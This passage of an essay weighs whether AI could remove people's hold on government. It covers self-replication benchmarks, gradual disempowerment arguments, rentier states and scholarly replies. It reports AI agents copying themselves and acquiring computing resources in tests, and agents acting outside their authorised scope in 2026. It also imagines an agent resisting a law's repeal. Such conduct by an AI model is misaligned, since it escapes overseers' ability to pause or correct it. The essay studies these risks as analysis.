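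### Tests of self-replication

An organisation without people would also have to survive the loss of a server or a supplier. The closest official tests concern self-replication, in which an AI agent sets up a working copy of itself on another computer. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, the agent must be able to obtain resources such as money, copy the model's files from wherever they are kept, install them on another computer, and keep them running there for a long time.

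The institute's benchmark, *RepliBench*, tests these abilities with 86 tasks. The five leading models first tested, in 2025, did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. They could rent cloud computers and copy files that had only simple protection, but they struggled to pass financial firms' identity checks and to set up lasting copies of themselves.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has the latest official results on AI self-replication. Success rates on its tests rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they had trouble gaining and keeping access to new computers. It had no evidence of models trying to replicate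 spontaneously.

A score on separate tasks also overstates the chance of completing the whole process. If each of the four abilities worked 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four would work about 13 per cent of the time. That figure would be higher if the agent could keep trying and lower if it faced alert defenders. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those the institute tested, so its results may already be too low. Live in the Future describes a 2026 test in which the research group Palisade also found that agents could copy themselves, though under conditions that greatly favoured them.

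Copies would also have to cover their own costs. *SOCK* (2025), another benchmark, criticises earlier experiments for giving too little weight to real constraints such as the cost of computing. If one copy needed eight processors at $2 an hour each, it would need about $140,000 a year. If defenders removed 10 per cent of all copies each week, the average copy would last about ten weeks. The number of copies would grow only if the average copy set up and funded more than one successor in that time.

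In 2026 some AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authorised scope, and both developers then paused some training or use, as the Associated Press and Anthropic's August post reported. They could do this because they controlled the computers their models ran on. They could not pause an agent in this way if it had copied itself elsewhere and could pay for its own computing.

### What AI does in government

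Government records describe much more ordinary uses of AI. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that 11 American agencies reported 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 the year before. Their uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. These totals might include both a chatbot that drafts emails and a model that reads medical scans, so they don't show how many systems act without human approval.

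Agencies sometimes get AI without setting out to buy it. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) includes cases in which suppliers added AI to products that agencies were already using. In those cases, someone at the supplier still chose to add the AI.

The inventories also have gaps. FedScoop reports that the Small Business Administration did not publish one until spring 2026, although a 2022 law required one every year. An internal list from 2024 had 21 entries. The agency had used machine learning since at least 2021, when it introduced a tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. It has since discontinued that tool, so the agency could evidently still switch off software it had not publicly listed.

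Several people can usually turn off an AI system in the American government. White House rules of April 2025 require human oversight of AI with major effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must stop using such a system if it fails minimum standards, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. A supplier that hosts the model can also withdraw it. An AI agent has no power to commit federal money by itself, because only a contracting officer, an official with written authority, can sign a contract that binds the government.

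### Which needs software can meet alone

Linked databases and risk models already produce grounds for acting, one of the four things an administration needs, without human help. Software can also hold and spend money without a bank, but the money has to come from customers, taxpayers or a founder. Software agents can do a growing share of office work, though people still build the computers, supply the electricity and repair what breaks.

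Software cannot give itself legal authority. A company may keep the private rights its founder obtained for it, but public powers come from the state, and judges and police have to enforce both.

However, these organisations' dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because an electricity company or a hosting firm serves its own purposes and needn't know what its customers do. Suppose two LLCs that own each other have an endowment and publish a blacklist of tenants. They could keep people out of homes for years with the help of suppliers who had never heard of the list. A court or a hosting firm could stop them, but somebody would first have to trace the list to the companies and persuade the court or firm to act.

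## The argument over whether AI removes the human hold on institutions

An organisation run by software would still need people for electricity and repairs. States and economies depend on people for nearly all their work and most of their money. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that this dependence is the main reason governments and markets serve people, and that AI could remove it even if no machine rebels and nobody plans it.

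This claim is much broader than one about a single benefits agency, but it is relevant to agencies too. Judges could stop SyRI, and ministers could eventually drop Robodebt, only because people still ran the courts and the cabinet.

### The argument in four premises

Kulveit and colleagues call an institution aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want. People keep institutions aligned partly on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because institutions can't run without them. A government funded by taxes benefits from a productive workforce, so it has a reason to pay for schools. Police officers who live in a city may refuse to fire on its residents. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unintended influence matters more than voting, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

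Their argument has four main premises:

- States and markets serve people largely because they depend on people's work, taxes and consent.
- AI can replace much of what people contribute.
- Competition rewards those who make the replacement.
- Nothing else will reliably keep institutions serving people.

If all four are true, people will gradually lose influence over their institutions, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

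In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink, and so would the spending that makes it profitable to produce goods such as coffee for ordinary people. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But this would create a political problem, because citizens would depend on the state for money while the state no longer depended on them.

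Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people would lose influence but remain comfortable, from absolute disempowerment, in which they would struggle to get food or housing. In the extreme case, states would end up "optimizing for their own persistence and power". Such a state would be an automated bureaucracy independent of human purposes in the strongest sense, because it would serve nobody.

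### States that live on oil

Some governments already depend less than others on taxing their citizens because their revenue comes largely from oil, gas or minerals. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence for the first premise.

Equatorial Guinea fits the argument well. After companies found large oil fields there in the 1990s, it became one of Africa's richest countries per head, yet much of the population stayed poor under a president who had held power since 1979. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil tended to be less democratic.

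Norway, the obvious counterexample, found its first big oil field in 1969 and has remained a democracy with generous public services. Botswana has depended heavily on diamonds for most of its history, but in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence, though diamond sales had slumped by then. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that oil began to harm democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took over the profits from foreign companies.

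The Gulf monarchies complicate the argument further. In Qatar, nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and have hardly any political rights. Citizens pay no income tax but receive free schooling, health care and often a government job. So the state treats the foreigners whose labour it needs worse than the citizens it could most easily do without. Weber pointed out that slaves, too, were indispensable but powerless.

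A state's dependence on people seems to give them influence only if they can withhold what it needs, and migrant workers whom an employer can have deported mostly can't. A state that needs its people also doesn't always respond by serving them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Agustina Paglayan's research on the origins of public schools, but she found that governments often expanded primary schooling after civil wars to teach obedience.

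The first premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. Citizens who already had strong parliaments and courts have generally kept them when oil money arrived, which is encouraging for established democracies. But Norway still needs its citizens to work as nurses, soldiers and tax officials. Oil revenue replaces people's taxes but not their work, so the experience of oil states is not evidence of what would happen if a government needed neither.

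### Replacing officials, soldiers and consent

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Seb Krier consider what would happen if governments had artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human decision-making in every field. They describe one design in which a single vast system handles any task an agency has, and another in which many AI agents each weigh the relevant factors dispassionately. Either could decide faster and more predictably than officials do.

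They don't think this would necessarily be good for citizens. A state with such systems might become too powerful to resist, while a state whose private rivals had better AI might become too weak to govern. They also accept that the systems could be inscrutable and reduce people's freedom. Although they write about efficiency and Kulveit and colleagues write about decline, the two groups largely agree that AI could replace officials and that this could be dangerous.

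Soldiers and police matter more than clerks in this argument because rulers have always needed them to carry out orders. Even totalitarian states have had to keep their security forces reasonably loyal. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would reduce the number of people who could refuse orders.

Consent is harder to replace. Most people pay their taxes without anyone forcing them, and a government without that consent would have to watch everybody and work out who was likely to disobey. Farrell and Shalizi, whose 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute is the fullest reply to ideas like those of Bullock and his co-authors, cite the difficulty authoritarian states face when frightened people hide their opinions. The more effectively a state represses dissent, the fewer examples of it its software has to learn from. This limits prediction, but a state that can get away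 with punishing people more or less at random may not need to predict very well.

### Competition that continues whoever takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch stated the third premise most clearly in a 2021 essay on what he called robust agent-agnostic processes. Such a process is hard to stop and doesn't depend on which people or machines carry it out. If one participant drops out, another takes over the role because the same rewards are available.

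Critch's main example is the production web. A company automates its purchasing because software answers in seconds, and then prefers suppliers that answer equally fast. A supplier whose managers take a day to read each contract loses orders. Its owners can replace the managers, but the new managers face the same choice between automating and losing orders. Eventually the automated companies supply one another with everything they need. Critch and Stuart Russell wrote in 2023 that these companies would then have no incentive from production or consumption to protect human well-being.

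Expectations can speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to train for it, which leaves employers short of staff and makes them more likely to use AI.

In *The Handover* (2023), the British political scientist David Runciman compares AI with states and companies, which he regards as artificial agents that people built centuries ago. A state can go to war, and it can remain bound by a treaty or a debt long after everyone who agreed to it has died. People have therefore lived with powerful artificial decision-makers for a long time, often to their benefit. But states and companies have so far needed people to do their work, and Runciman worries about what they might become if AI did it instead.

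Some institutions face much stronger competition than others. A factory that falls behind its rivals closes, and an army that falls behind may lose a war. But a benefits office has no rivals, because claimants can't take their applications elsewhere. Neither Dutch student finance nor Robodebt had a competitor to keep up with. The third premise therefore applies to government agencies mainly through the wider economy and rivalry between states.

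Laws can also stop a process that no single participant can leave. A British mill owner in 1830 who refused to employ young children would have had higher costs than his competitors. The Factory Act of 1833 banned most textile mills from employing children under nine, so owners who complied could no longer be undercut by neighbours who obeyed the same law. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI also changes the balance between countries, so a government that restricts it may lose ground to one that doesn't. This probably makes restrictions harder to agree on, but many industrial countries eventually restricted child labour while competing with one another.

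### Could people take the decisions back?

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend, because it has to rule out every check that might keep institutions serving people, including elections and courts. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can also influence these checks, as the tobacco industry did when it spent its profits on influencing governments and public opinion. The American historian Jill Lepore thinks something similar has already happened to politics. In a 2024 New Yorker essay and in lectures, she has described an "artificial state", in which campaigns and companies use digital systems to automate political debate and so reduce citizens to targets for messages.

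Lepore has also written a history of Simulmatics, a company founded in 1959 that claimed its computers could predict how Americans would vote. The company went bankrupt in 1970. People selling political technology have an interest in exaggerating its power, and critics who believe them may repeat the exaggeration.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, tries to show why people's loss of influence would be permanent. Policy myopia is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower and larger dangers. In Sahoo's account, AI systems amplify whatever attracts the most attention, so governments spend their money and experts on emergencies. As governments delegate more decisions to AI to keep up, officials lose the ability to question it, and the values designers built into the systems remain after people's views have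 changed.

He expresses the loss of ability in an equation:

capacity next year = capacity this year × (1 − 0.08 × share of decisions delegated − 0.09 if officials don't use their skills)

If a government delegates everything and its officials stop practising, it loses 17 per cent of its remaining capacity every year. About 16 per cent of the original capacity is left after ten years, and less than 4 per cent after eighteen. Sahoo puts the point of no return at around 15 to 20 years.

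Sahoo's equation for capacity has no term for training or hiring, so capacity can never rise. He has therefore assumed that the loss of capacity is irreversible instead of deriving it. If training restored 10 points a year, capacity would settle at about 59 even with every decision delegated. He also reports that thorough reform would let capacity recover, which is impossible under this equation.

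A more basic problem is that his figures for the American budget don't match total federal spending. He reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. Those figures imply a total budget of less than $180 billion in both years. The government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007 and nearly $7 trillion in 2024.

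A more modest version of Sahoo's idea is well supported. Officials who no longer decide cases do lose the ability to decide them, and restoring it costs money, as with Australia's penalty system, but Australia could still pay for it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more generally in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, an alternative to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone defending the fourth premise would have to show how all three disappear.

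### AI as another kind of bureaucracy

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a social technology, meaning a systematic way of reorganising relations among people, like markets and bureaucracies. They think much of this debate starts from the mistaken idea that it is a new kind of being. Social technologies work by simplifying. A price reduces a farmer's year to one number, and a census reduces a family to a few categories. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, does something similar to an enormous body of text. None of these has intentions, although people have long talked about markets and nations as if they did.

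Simplification creates winners and losers. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain stores then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it at the higher grade. Farmers believed someone was robbing them but found it hard to explain how. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar struggles over AI, in which people may find it even harder to say what has happened to them.

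Their main argument against replacing officials is that the work requires trade-offs between goals. During the Depression, the American agency that ran public works had to choose between helping unemployed people immediately and reviving the economy. Suppose one project would employ 1,000 people now, while another would employ 400 now and lead to 800 jobs later. If a later job counts for half as much as a job today, the first project is better, by 1,000 to 800. If it counts for 90 per cent as much, the second is better, by 1,120 to 1,000. A computer can do these sums, but no calculation can determine how much a later job should count. Officials at every level make such choices, often by adjusting to what other officials are doing, so they do much more than carry out orders from the top.

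They add that statistical models do well on common cases by sacrificing accuracy on rare ones. An experienced official who meets an unusual case may realise that the rule itself needs rethinking, whereas a model may put the case in the wrong category with high confidence.

These are good reasons not to hand a government over to AI, but weaker reasons to think that it won't happen or that the result wouldn't last. Software can apply a weighting that nobody has justified, and an office can act on the output. Robodebt lasted four years despite striking a terrible balance between accuracy and savings.

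Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be harder to control than either critics fear or enthusiasts hope, partly because nobody can see exactly what the models leave out. This is reassuring if a dictator is trying to take control, but the same obscurity would also hinder a parliament trying to correct an agency.

They also leave much of the case for gradual disempowerment unanswered. Farrell explains in *AI as Social Technology* that they had planned to cover markets and democracy too, but bureaucracy alone took more than 10,000 words. Even if AI is a social technology, a government could lose its reason to care about workers if it stopped needing their taxes.

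### A loop doesn't need intentions

Farrell and Shalizi are right that we need not treat a language model as an agent with its own goals. But a system can perpetuate itself without having goals. Kulveit and colleagues write that people could lose influence without deliberate action by AIs.

Suppose a city lets a program issue parking fines and spend the revenue on issuing more. Each notice costs $2 to produce, and one driver in ten pays the $30 fine, while the rest ignore it or contest it successfully. In the first month the program sends 10,000 notices, which cost $20,000 and bring in $30,000, enough for 15,000 notices the next month. The number grows by half every month until there are no more drivers to fine. This growth doesn't depend on whether the drivers parked illegally, and the program contains no representation of itself or its survival.

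This program meets both conditions for self-perpetuation. It would stop if the payments stopped, and it continues even though the drivers get nothing they value. If fewer than one driver in fifteen paid, each round of notices would bring in less than it cost and the program would shrink, again without any decision to shrink it.

People are still involved, since the council passed the law and drivers pay partly because they fear the courts, so the example doesn't show that software can escape human control. It shows only that proving AI has no intentions wouldn't rule out a self-perpetuating bureaucracy, just as proving that Horizon had no intent to harm wouldn't have ruled out the false debts it reported.

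Whether AI has goals matters more for how hard a system would be to stop. If the council repealed its law, the parking program would do nothing to prevent it. An AI agent told to maximise revenue might look for another legal power to use, or draft a report on the dangers of repeal. It would only need to be able to find new means to the goal its owner gave it, and could do so without being conscious or hostile. Farrell and Shalizi's view of AI as a social technology fits the parking program well, but it is a weaker fit for the agent.

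### Keeping responsibility with people

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that governments can use AI without losing human responsibility. They use the term "ethics sink" for cases where responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as the responsible party. It resembles Davies's accountability sink, with a machine in place of the rulebook. In their view, ethics sinks come from choices about how to design the software and the office around it, so officials can choose differently.

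One argument against holding AI responsible is that punishing it would achieve nothing, however intelligent it is. An official behaves well partly because she could lose her job or go to prison. A developer can make software respond to penalties too, but can just as easily remove that response or erase the software's memory of the penalties. Someone who can be punished must therefore answer for what the software does.

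Schmitz and Bryson propose three rules for agencies that use AI. An agency should always have clear lines of accountability leading to people. Those people must be able to check that the AI's output is correct. And the agency should adopt AI only where it harms neither the faithful application of the law nor the long-term stability a civil service provides. They think checking is feasible even when nobody understands a model's inner workings. For example, if AI marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check its work by reading both.

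They also describe how this could go wrong. Human officials have different moral views, so some will question an order that others accept. Replacing them with AI could remove that variety, which is a source of resistance to a bad government. An agency that relies on one supplier could also be blackmailed, or lose its system if the supplier went bankrupt.

This is a convincing account of how a government could use AI responsibly, but Kulveit and colleagues ask whether governments will. If an official takes 20 minutes to decide a case and 15 to check the AI's decision properly, an agency that checks every case saves only a quarter of its staff time. If it checks one case in ten, it saves over 90 per cent. Random checks might find a common error, but they would miss most individual mistakes. An agency with a tight budget will be tempted to check only a sample anyway, so rules like those of Schmitz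 and Bryson would need a court or legislature to enforce them.

### Institutions that might wear out

Two American law professors, Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, expect AI to make institutions collapse rather than last forever. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, they argue that AI erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people. Courts, universities and newspapers stay useful because the people inside them argue, take risks and correct each other. If AI takes over that work, they think, these institutions will lose the public's trust and their ability to adapt, and eventually break down.

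Hartzog and Silbey identify a real danger, but it threatens some institutions more than others. If nobody trusts a newspaper, it loses its readers and then its income, but a tax office in the same position can still take money from people's wages. The Post Office went on using Horizon for years after a judge had found it unreliable.

An institution can also lose what made it valuable and keep everything else. If a court let AI write all its judgments and its judges gradually stopped reading them, Hartzog and Silbey could fairly say that AI had destroyed the court, even though it would keep its building, its budget and its power to send people to prison. Their forecast therefore contradicts the idea of a self-perpetuating bureaucracy less than it seems to. They predict that institutions will drift away from what made them valuable, and whether an institution then closes depends on whether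 it needs anyone's trust to get money and authority.

### What chatbot conversations can show

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of measurements in this debate, though it covers individuals' chatbot use rather than institutions. The researchers, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation might lead someone to believe something false, leave moral judgements to the chatbot, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect the person's own values.

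Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might seriously distort someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users approved of the risky ones more often than average.

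The classifier was within one level of human raters' judgements over 95 per cent of the time. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Sharma and colleagues also saw only single conversations, and usually couldn't tell what people did afterwards.

The approval ratings are the finding most relevant to institutions because, if people like advice that weakens their own judgement, an agency can't rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether its chatbot is good for them. This gives some support to Kulveit and colleagues' doubt that people's deliberate choices will be enough to protect them.

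The study can't show whether institutions need people less. A woman may use a chatbot wisely, understand her situation and still lose her benefit because of software she can't challenge. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering in itself. They compare it to forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS, a sensible comparison for individuals. But an agency whose clerks have forgotten how to calculate a benefit can no longer correct its software, even if every clerk thinks clearly and is content.

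### Facts, concepts and forecasts

Some of these disagreements are empirical, including how far taxation has made governments responsive and how often officials catch a machine's mistakes. The evidence from oil states and from experiments with reviewers doesn't fully support any side, but it could improve.

Other disagreements are mainly about concepts. Runciman calls states and companies artificial agents because they make decisions that outlast their members. Farrell and Shalizi deny that such things have intentions. Schmitz and Bryson reserve moral agency for those whom punishment can influence. They could all agree on every detail of how an agency refused a claim and still describe it differently, so no experiment will settle which words are best. The choice still matters because a law that treats software as responsible may let its owner escape blame.

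The forecasts differ more sharply, and future events could count against each of them.

| Source | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions become more capable but serve people less | Governments living mainly on taxes from AI companies go on extending rights and services |
| Bullock, Hammond and Krier | AGI can do officials' work faster and more predictably | Agencies with very capable AI still need about as many officials |
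| Farrell and Shalizi | Messy combinations of AI and bureaucracy that nobody fully controls | Leaders use AI to steer a large agency precisely for years |
| Hartzog and Silbey | Civic institutions lose expertise and trust, and break down | Courts or universities use AI heavily and keep both |

No country has yet provided most of these tests, because none gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies. For now, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These would measure how much people have delegated, but not whether they could take it back. A government could test that more directly by switching off an agency's software for a week, with warning and a backup ready, and counting how many cases the remaining staff could decide correctly.
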